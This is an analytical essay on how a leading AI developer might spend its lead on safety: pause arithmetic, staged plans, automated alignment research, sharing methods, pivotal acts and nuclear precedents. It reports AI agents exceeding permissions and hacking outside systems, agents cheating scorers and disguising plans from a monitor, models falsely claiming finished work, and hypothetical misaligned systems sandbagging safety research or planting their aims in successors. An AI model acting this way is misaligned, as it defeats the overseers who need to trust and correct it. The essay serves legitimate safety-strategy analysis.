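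A finish line is more likely if AI gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* argues that without one, losing would be much less frightening, because other countries could resist the winner and might catch up in time. If the winner did gain such an advantage, losing could seem nearly as bad as a disaster, which would push e towards 1. In the earlier example, where complete safety takes ten months, a leader needs a five-month lead to take the full ten months if e is 0.5, and a ten-month lead if e is 1.

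## How much safety work could a lead buy?

The ten months of safety work in that example were only an illustration. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a very powerful AI system safe, so nobody can say whether a given lead is long enough. But we can roughly estimate how much safety work could be done during a lead. That amount depends mostly on which of the leader's resources runs out first.

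### Money, computing power and months

Money probably won't be the first limit on how much safety work a lead could buy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running an AI agent that does alignment research at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, one person's pay for an hour would cover an hour's work by 37 agents.

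Computing power is scarcer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a leading developer might divide it during an 18-month takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates the top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the developer puts half of its computing power into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group.

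The developer could do more safety research, especially in the early months, by using chips that would otherwise serve its customers. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 51 percent. The developer would lose revenue but none of its lead, because every new capability would still arrive on time. However, the supply of those chips is limited. According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier developer devoted at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that a company in that position would do better to take the chips from capability research, even though doing so would use up its lead.

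A leader has few ways to gain more time. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its systems. Catching up would take longer than the current gap, presumably because the rival has fewer chips and would have no newer models to copy. The leader could therefore pause for about a year at most without losing its lead.

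In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from later systems every 2.9 months. Without any protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as his proposed ceiling, which is close to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month. Getting under the ceiling would take nearly six halvings, or about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, from the 18-month takeoff and a year of delay. In principle, it could therefore get under the ceiling even if safety research were only 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. In practice the research would have to be somewhat more productive than that, because the developer also needs chips to build the systems.

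The same 2.9-month halving time gives a rough estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, since 1 − e^(−1.39) is 0.75. A six-month pause divides this by 2^(6/2.9), or about 4.2, which leaves a hazard of 0.33 and a 28 percent chance of catastrophe. The table assumes that the developer pauses at the start of the takeoff, puts everything into safety, and then continues as it would have without the pause. It leaves out any danger during the pause. The last column shows the results if the danger takes twice as long to halve.

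| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe, halving every 2.9 months | Chance of catastrophe, halving every 5.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 2 months | 58% | 66% |
| 6 months | 28% | 49% |
| 9 months | 15% | 38% |
| 12 months | 8% | 28% |

These percentages are much less certain than they look. Gan chose the 2.9-month figure to fit the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The model also assumes steady progress. If alignment depends on one particular insight, a pause that ends just before anyone has it would achieve very little.

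Pausing also makes computing power less scarce. In the scenario, a developer's computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late can match its original pace of capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can then use the freed three eighths for safety without falling further behind.

### Plans for leads of different lengths

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the options by how much time there is for safety work and who provides it.

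| Plan | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | 1 to 3 years | A lead that the US government secures |
| C | 2 to 9 months | A leading company spends its own lead |
| D | Almost none | A small team inside a company works with limited computing power |

He adds a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort and the best option is to build political will. He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how much he thinks time matters. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where people inside AI companies can make the most difference.

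Plans A and B depend on governments. Companies' leads so far are only long enough for Plans C and D. The seven-month American lead over China would be enough for Plan C if all the leading American companies slowed down together. One company's lead over the next is typically only about seven weeks, which is closer to Plan D. But a company or country with a decisive strategic advantage could take Plan A's ten years without anyone else's agreement.

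AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), which announced it in July, its message is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Later that month, in an interview for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time. If he is right, the shorter leads in Plan C are not enough, unless AI can do much more in three months than people can.

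### Saving the lead for the end

The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* works out Plan C in detail. It is written for a company whose rivals will overtake it within one to twelve months, and whose leaders are willing to accept large costs, such as a delay of several months, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Its two authors call it a very rough draft. The plan has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** This phase has already begun, and it lasts until AI makes the company's AI research staff about three times as productive. Until then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to speed up safety work very much.
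2. **Using AI for safety work.** The systems are now very useful for safety research. They are also capable enough that the company has to worry about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The company continues to make them more capable.
3. **The pause.** This starts when the systems are capable enough to take over AI development and safety research, if only the company could trust them. The company stops improving their general abilities and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy and better at safety work.
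4. **After the handoff.** The company lets its AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, dealing with rivals and making strategic decisions.

The company keeps part of its lead for the last phase because the AI systems will also need time, either to make each new system safe while rivals race to catch up or to find a way to stop the rivals.

The main argument for pausing late, described in *Against racing to AGI*, is that stronger systems can do more of the safety research and are better examples to study. One of the roadmap's authors expects AI to speed up safety research less than AI research in general, because safety work is harder to check and less well understood. In one of his estimates, the speed-up for safety is the general speed-up raised to the power of 0.6. If AI makes AI research 3 times as fast, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, and if it makes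 AI research 15 times as fast, safety research goes about 5 times as fast. By this estimate, a month's pause late in the second phase would produce more than two and a half times as much safety work as a month's pause at its start.

Gan's analysis gives a reason to pause earlier. What researchers learn early protects every later system, and a late pause can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened. A rough comparison that accounts for both points still favors a late month over an early one if the late month produces 2.6 times as much work and at least 38 percent of the total danger is still to come. The roadmap relies on most of the danger coming after the pause. This is plausible, because the systems become far more powerful after the handoff, but nobody can confirm it in advance. The roadmap openly accepts some risk of losing control earlier in exchange for more time before the handoff.

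A company with an unusually large lead could pause before the critical level and again on reaching it. If the company's security is poor and its Chinese rivals progress mainly by stealing its models and methods, slowing down early loses almost none of its lead, because the rivals slow down too. In that case, American companies might advance only as fast as China would on its own, and save their pause for later. This also partly applies to followers that rely on distillation.

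The company could also use AI labour to lengthen its lead. The roadmap's suggestions include building tools to verify international agreements, which would make it easier for governments to slow down together, and demonstrating dangerous capabilities so that other people take the risk seriously. Some alternatives to a handoff take too long for Plan C. For example, scanning human brains and running them on computers would give a company fast workers with human values, but the roadmap guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with an enormous effort.

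They don't expect Plan C to make AI very safe. They write that misaligned AI taking over is "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan, because a company with so little time will have to go ahead while the risk is still substantial. They recommend the plan as the best use of a short lead, but expect real companies to act much less reasonably. They think companies will probably improve their systems past the point where they should have paused, and might never decide on a handoff, only to find that events are moving too fast for people to follow.

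### How much faster AI can make safety research

Suppose AI can do 80 percent of safety research 30 times as fast as people can, and the other 20 percent still takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days for the slow part and 80/30, or about 2.7 days, for the rest. That is 22.7 days, so the research goes about 4.4 times as fast. A six-month pause would produce as much safety research as about 26 months at the old pace.

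Unlimited AI labour would help only a little more. If the fast part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, and six months would produce 30 months of work. Raising the share of the research that AI can speed up would help much more. If AI could do 95 percent of the research 30 times as fast, six months would produce about 73 months of work. A company planning for a pause should therefore worry most about the parts of safety research that AI can't speed up.

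Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, argues that safety researchers working at the last minute could not go ten times faster by hiring ten times as many people. Developing the basic concepts of a new field seems especially likely to take years, and convincing others of them may take several more. Complicated tools and infrastructure take time to design, test and repair. Researchers might also discover that the whole approach to building the AI was wrong when it was too late to start again.

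Byrnes had human researchers in mind. AI researchers could think faster as well as be more numerous, which weakens his point about concepts. But faster thinking doesn't change how long it takes to train a large model, to watch how a system behaves over several weeks of work, or for a company's leaders to understand a result well enough to act on it.

A fivefold speed-up in safety research may not be enough if capability research speeds up more. Suppose AI makes capability research 15 times as fast and safety research 5 times as fast, in line with the roadmap's estimate. A month of both would then produce 15 months' worth of progress on capabilities and only 5 on safety. To restore the old balance, the developer would have to pause capability work for the next two months while safety caught up. A developer with a six-month lead could do this three times before its lead was gone. By then it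 would have made almost four years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the next system would still need the same pause.

A project can do some of the slow work before the pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises a leading project to prepare detailed research agendas and experimental protocols before AI systems can speed up safety research. Otherwise, researchers would spend the first weeks of the pause deciding what to do with those systems.

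### What automated researchers have achieved

Anthropic has tested whether AI can do alignment research on its own. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Claude looked for ways to use weak AI models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, Chen and colleagues published a larger experiment on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

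For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it had closed, and the agents shared their results. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

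The agents improved the models on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, and about 85 percent for deception. The best-scoring methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, as did the methods that Chen and colleagues tried on models up to 4.7 times larger. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips that trained the models.

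Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures the people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people submitted their ideas once and could not improve them after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

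The agents took roughly as long to beat the best human proposal as the people were given to write theirs. But they provided cheap labour that could run many experiments without supervision, which matters most when a company has plenty of money and chips but too few experienced researchers.

Another part of the study is closer to what a leader would need, a weaker system that helps align its stronger successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and found one that closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That solution needed only about 2,400 training examples.

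This result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was correcting. The two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch's index, a gap of about seven weeks at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A leader relying on this method during an intelligence explosion would have to repeat it over many such gaps, or hope it worked over much larger ones. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also already been trained on some alignment-related data, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to align it from scratch.

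The experiment covered only failures that existing tests can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test. Others may appear only when a system works on a task for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. If most of the remaining work involves such failures, safety would improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can take over the parts of safety research that are easy to check, but much weaker evidence of how large those parts are.

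### Trusting the first system

All of these plans assume that the early system does the work honestly. If it is misaligned, the advantage may belong to it rather than to the company. The roadmap discusses what such a system would want. Later and far more powerful systems will get their values from whoever trains them, so a misaligned system has a strong reason to plant its own aims in its successor. It also has a reason to do poor safety research on purpose, since good research might reveal that it is misaligned. A company that handed over control after a faulty six-month pause would be giving its lead, and any decisive strategic advantage that followed, to an AI system that had deceived it.

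The developers' experience in 2026 gives some reason for caution. AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI exceeded their permissions during security tests, and some broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards. In its assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not detected misalignment this serious. The company found no single cause, though biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, possibly because of changes in training. It has added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, but still finds it difficult to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

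These incidents show that a careful developer can miss a serious problem in the kind of system it would rely on during a pause, though by themselves they don't show that the agents were secretly working against their developers.

In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitoring system and a second review also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Some had built training data that imitated the tests, and some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed it. None of this affected the reported results. But the count includes only detected cheating, and Anthropic says its monitoring works partly because current models tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning, which future models might not do.

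An honest system could still mislead a company. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan that draws on proposals by Joshua Clymer and others. The developer first builds agents that can do practical alignment research and confirms that they are not scheming. These agents then help produce the evidence that the next generation is safe, and each generation does the same for the next. People gradually hand over more of the research, and the developer gives the agents the main responsibility for it once they are better than people at all the relevant tasks.

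Bowkis and colleagues worry about safety work that people can't reliably judge, such as deciding whether good behaviour in tests means that a much more capable system will behave well in the world. Training an agent to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes they notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system. Current models already cheat or make false claims when work is difficult. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time.

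Evidence from many similar agents can also seem stronger than it is. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly suggesting that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all five would be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Copies of one AI system share training and blind spots, so they are more likely than independent human researchers to make the same mistake.

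Errors can also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of correctly aligning its successor, ten successive generations will all succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Smaller steps between generations should each be more likely to succeed, but the developer would need more of them.

One reply is that the first system doesn't need to be very powerful. It only has to help align a system slightly more capable than itself, as Sonnet 5 did. People can check a weaker system's work more easily, and such a system would be less able to deceive them or escape. The roadmap predicts that smarter systems wouldn't speed up research much at the pause stage anyway, because people would have to hold the systems back until they understood the results well enough to trust them.

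The earlier arithmetic supports this reply. If a more modest system made 80 percent of safety research 10 times as fast instead of 30, a six-month pause would produce about 21 months of work instead of 26. The difference is small because the slow 20 percent would take up most of the time in either case. If that slow part is mostly people checking results, a company would gain more from better ways of checking than from a stronger AI researcher.

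The reply is convincing for research that people can check, which includes most of what Chen and colleagues tested. It is weaker for the judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because a weak system might make the same mistakes as its reviewers. It also doesn't cover the handoff, when AI systems take over a company's research and strategy and people no longer check most of their work. The systems must then be both trustworthy and capable enough to handle problems their makers didn't foresee. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* therefore advises projects to set firm limits on AI systems' authority before automated researchers arrive.

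## Would the leader's safety work protect systems built by others?

A leader could align every system it builds and still suffer a catastrophe caused by someone else's. Suppose its own system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and four rivals each later build a system with an independent 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8^4, or about 61 percent. Making the leader's system perfectly safe would lower that only to about 59 percent. Halving the risk from each rival's system instead would lower it to about 38 percent.

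This calculation is too pessimistic if the leader's aligned systems could protect people from systems built by others, for example by repairing software before a hostile AI attacks it. Barnett and Scher doubt that such defences would be enough, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. If they are right, the leader also has to do something about the other systems themselves.

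The alignment roadmap for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* outlines four ways a leader could prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence. The leader could give its alignment method to competitors, outpace them, stop them through regulation, or stop them by force or sabotage. In the roadmap, the leader's AI systems would do most of this, because people would already have handed strategy over to them.

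### Giving the method away

If the alignment method is cheap enough, competitors will use it, and many developers will have aligned systems. The leader's lead must be long enough for it to find the method and for its rivals to adopt it before their own systems become dangerous. If the leader is six months ahead and its rivals need two months to adopt the method, the leader has four months to find it.

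Even a free safety method costs a company money if it causes delays. Suppose a rival thinks its unsafe system has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost it $40 billion. Removing this risk would be worth $2 billion to the company. If it loses $500 million in sales to competitors for each month it falls behind, it will adopt a method that delays it by up to four months. It will refuse one that takes six months, because the delay would cost $3 billion. An accident might cost the rest of the world another $400 billion, which would make the method worth $22 billion to everyone together, but the company has little reason to count other people's losses.

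The leader could change the company's decision by finding a faster method, paying the missing $1 billion, or persuading the company that the danger is greater than it thinks. A company that puts the chance of an accident at 1 percent would accept a delay of less than a month, so good evidence of danger may help as much as a better method. Faster progress would make sharing less effective by raising the cost of delay. If a month's delay cost $2 billion, the company would accept a delay of only one month.

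The leader might instead offer rivals a finished, aligned model, but anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A safety method might also fail on systems with a different design.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes much more sharing as part of an agreement between the United States and China. Developers would publish what happens in their frontier training data centres, including their model designs and alignment techniques, and several companies in several countries could reach similar levels of capability. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post, supports the idea because it would make alignment rules much easier to work out and enforce. Without an agreement, though, a leader that published everything would give away its lead along with its safety methods.

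Even if every developer adopted the method, it might only make each system obey its owner. One owner could order its AI to hide, build up strength and attack before anyone else did. A few governments might deter one another from this, as the nine nuclear-armed states have so far, but deterrence would be harder among hundreds of owners. Sharing an alignment method would therefore leave Bostrom's political problem unsolved.

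### Outrunning everyone

If the safe method still slows development, the leader could use it alone and try to stay ahead. If its precautions cut its speed to 80 percent of its rivals', it would lose a fifth of a month of its lead every month. The lead of two to nine months that Greenblatt allows for Plan C would then last 10 to 45 months. At half speed, it would last 4 to 18 months.

The leader would have to reach a commanding position before its lead ran out. The roadmap's example is a leader that uses very capable AI to develop nanotechnology, which might improve so quickly that a short lead became a huge advantage. A leader that misjudged the timing would have invested in safety only to be overtaken by a developer that hadn't.

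Being ahead also doesn't stop a rival from releasing a dangerous system. To protect everyone, the leader would need systems strong enough to contain anything a rival built, which would probably require something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

### Using the law

A leader could ask its government to ban competitors from building advanced AI, or to require every developer to use the safe method. The requirement would remove most of the cost in the earlier example, because if every company had to spend the same six months on safety, none would lose many sales to the others.

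The leader wouldn't need to be far ahead of its rivals for this, but it would need enough time to convince the government and for the law to take effect. It would also have to overcome suspicion about its motives, because a company that asks for a ban on its competitors stands to make a great deal of money from it. The roadmap describes that outcome as regulatory capture. A hurried law could also require a method that later turned out not to work.

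National laws wouldn't bind developers abroad, so they would protect the world only if other governments adopted similar ones. Enforcement might then be feasible because advanced AI needs so many chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that all the companies and factories that make these chips are in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence. Those two governments could tell the chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

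If a hidden project somehow obtained all of the missing 1.5 percent of chips, it would have about one chip for every 66 elsewhere. The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times the computing power gives a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, a legal project that used all the other chips would have 66 times the computing power and be about 20 months ahead. But if the legal projects stopped, the hidden one could eventually catch up and pass them.

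### Force, sabotage and the pivotal act

The roadmap's most drastic options include hacking competitors, planting secret loyalties in their AI systems, and taking over the world through persuasion or a private army. Taking over the world would require a decisive strategic advantage, including some way to overcome nuclear-armed states.

Sabotage could begin with a much smaller lead, but it would delay the victim only until it rebuilt. Barnett and Scher discuss countries slowing AI progress by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This could last only if security at those projects kept terrorists out but still let rival states monitor and sabotage them. States can probably monitor one another's projects well enough now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. They rate the risk of war as high.

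Many AI safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work. He reasoned that the first group to align a powerful AI would still face destruction if a less careful group built its own months or a few years later. In 2022 he gave the example of an AI that destroys all the world's graphics chips. He didn't recommend this, and offered it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would take.

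Critics object that a company destroying other people's chips would be using unauthorised force against billions of people who had never agreed to its rule. It would also have to keep watching for new projects, perhaps for decades, which would make it something like Bostrom's singleton.

The act could also be violent. If AI improves gradually, the leader won't have miraculous tools for disabling chips harmlessly. It would have to break into rival projects, then monitor the world closely enough to find new ones. Attacking another state's project could lead to nuclear war. People in charge might understandably hesitate, and by the time they felt forced to act, their rivals would be stronger and the fighting worse.

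Some people think a pivotal act must be feasible if AI is as dangerous as proponents of such acts fear. They argue that if whoever attacks first would win, a careful developer could win by acting first, and if nobody could stop rival projects, no attacker could take over for good. The ability to take over and the ability to stop rivals are closely related, but an attack could succeed and still kill millions of people, so a careful developer might refuse to launch one that a ruthless developer would.

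The leader could also be wrong, either about how dangerous its rivals are or about its own AI. The makers of an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act need to have aligned it extremely well, and they would be giving it permission to disable everything that might resist it. Mistakes become more likely as more developers gain the ability to act. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that an attack is justified, the chance that at least one attacks is about 40 percent.

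Even planning a pivotal act could do harm. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a company with such plans would frighten others and make them less willing to cooperate. The plans would also give the company's rivals a reason to hurry or to attack first.

### Letting a rival overtake

A leader could also stop improving its systems, put everything into alignment research and let its competitors pass it. It would then give its results to whichever company ended up handing control to AI. The roadmap presents this as a possible alternative for a responsible leader. This strategy would not require a lead, and by giving up its position the company would show governments and competitors that it really believed the danger was serious.

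The main doubt is whether competitors would use the research properly. On Gan's assumptions, six months of work devoted entirely to safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 28 percent. If there is a one-in-three chance that the company that overtakes the leader applies the results well, and the results otherwise have no effect, the average chance of catastrophe would be about 59 percent. The leader could get roughly the same reduction by pausing for two months and keeping the rest of its lead, though the pause would not directly make its rivals' systems safer.

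Executives who want to stay ahead have an obvious motive to believe that competitors would waste the research. The roadmap acknowledges this and calls it quite plausible that standing aside will look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight. It still describes companies as very unlikely to stand aside, because their chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. A company that stood aside would also lose access to the newest systems, and its research could become less relevant as competitors changed their designs.

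### Paying for a rival's safety

Nuclear weapons provide the closest precedent for a state helping to make a rival's dangerous technology safer. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing secrets about their weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, take this example from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Ding argues that complex safety technology is harder to share, because engineers have to work closely together to pass on practical knowledge, and rivals seldom trust each other enough for that.

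The United States turned down China's request for these locks in the 1990s and decided after 2001 not to give them to Pakistan, although it spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal in other ways. Newer locks were built deep into the warhead, so explaining them might have revealed how American weapons worked. In Pakistan's case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also an obstacle, and Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

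People may also fail to use a safety device they already have. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros for years so that the locks wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the Air Force was avoiding a safety tax of a few minutes' delay.

Money played a larger part as the Soviet Union broke up. In 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme received roughly that amount each year for two decades, about $8 billion in all, and other departments ran related programmes. In the 1990s, the Defense Department programme's annual funding was little more than 0.1% of American defence spending.

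By the early 2010s, the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Arms-control treaties also required large cuts, but the former Soviet states could hardly have afforded to dismantle so much so quickly on their own.

Securing nuclear material was harder because it required access to secret sites. In 2001, US government auditors reported that new American-funded security systems protected, at least partly, about a third of the roughly 600 tonnes of weapons-usable nuclear material that Russia held outside its weapons. Russia still barred American teams from about a hundred buildings because it feared revealing military secrets. Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* concludes that security improved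 in Russia, China and the United States through both joint work and each country's own efforts.

Political rivalry eventually ended most of the cooperation. Russia stopped most joint work on securing its nuclear material at the end of 2014, after its relations with the United States collapsed over Ukraine. American cooperation with China had always been more limited. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that it began after the two countries resumed contact in the early 1970s, when the United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn. In 2016 they jointly opened a centre for nuclear security near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, though experts from both countries still meet.

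A leading AI developer would find some things easier than the United States did. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the developer could send an alignment method to every competitor at once, whereas the United States had to upgrade nuclear facilities one building at a time. But Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer trying to outbuild the United States, so safety work didn't make it fall behind in a race. In the earlier example, Russia would be a rival that lost almost nothing from each month's delay, while a company a few weeks behind the AI leader could lose a great deal.

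The Americans also knew how to secure a warehouse, but nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. The Americans could watch workers cut up a missile, but a leader that shared an alignment method couldn't easily check whether a competitor had used it to train its models. Sharing the method may also help the competitor catch up, because better alignment may make an AI system more useful, whereas a better fence doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

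### What AI rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine this last problem. They identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They then consider these risks for four kinds of safety work.

| Kind of work | Example | A way it could go wrong |
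|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used for training | A rival builds in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on how to report AI accidents | Countries push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | A rival uses the computers to develop dangerous systems |
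| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests teach a rival how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can work together more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, because verification often only confirms what a developer has already claimed and protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws. These are reasoned judgments, and they didn't measure how much any shared project had helped a rival.

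Some of the risks have precedents. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their reasoning models. An evaluator who shared a similar trick with a rival today would improve the rival's model. Commercial collaboration can also have large effects. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced the field.

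Verification and protocols could help governments enforce a rule about alignment, but they don't supply an alignment method, which is harder to share safely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique that trains a model to give answers people rate highly, makes models both safer and more useful. Competitors would adopt a technique like that without a subsidy, because its safety tax is close to zero or even negative, but it would also help them catch up. A method that only made systems safer would reduce the leader's lead less, but competitors would have less reason to use it.

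Protecting model weights from theft may be the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear locks of the 1960s. The leader would benefit if its rivals' models were harder for terrorists to steal, and better security wouldn't make those models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret, as they already do with encryption. The standards would have to be general, since detailed ones might reveal weaknesses to a rival.

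## Would a leader choose to spend its advantage on safety?

In the racing model, the leader takes as many safety precautions as it can without losing. A real leader might prefer to stay as far ahead as possible, or to use its lead for profit or power. So the argument holds only if the leader wants to make later systems safe and has a large enough lead to do so.

### Why a leader might keep its lead

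Pressure from investors is one reason a leader might not spend its advantage on safety. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on the story of AI's growth, and a record third of American wealth is in the same shares. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could cost revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. That warning puts Anthropic in a better position to slow down, but shareholders can still sell if it does.

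A leader may also doubt that it is ahead, and fear losing first place during a pause that its lead seems to allow. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

The leader may even believe that winning is the safest thing it can do. Suppose a company has a 90 percent chance of finishing first, and thinks the risk of disaster is 10 percent if it wins and 30 percent if its rival does. The overall risk is then 12 percent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30). If a pause cut the risk if it wins to 6 percent but lowered its chance of finishing first to 70 percent, the overall risk would rise to 13.2 percent (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 30). If the company put its rival's risk at 15 percent, the same pause would reduce the overall risk from 10.5 to 8.7 percent. A company that thinks its rivals are dangerous enough will never see a reason to pause, and its rivals may reason the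 same way about it.

Some heads of AI companies reason this way about countries. According to *Against racing to AGI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones do.

### Why a leader might spend it

The people who run an AI company would suffer from a loss of control over AI along with everyone else, unlike a factory owner, who can live upwind of his own smoke. They also have less to lose by slowing down a little early if they expect a law that will slow everyone down, and doing so may gain them some influence over the rules.

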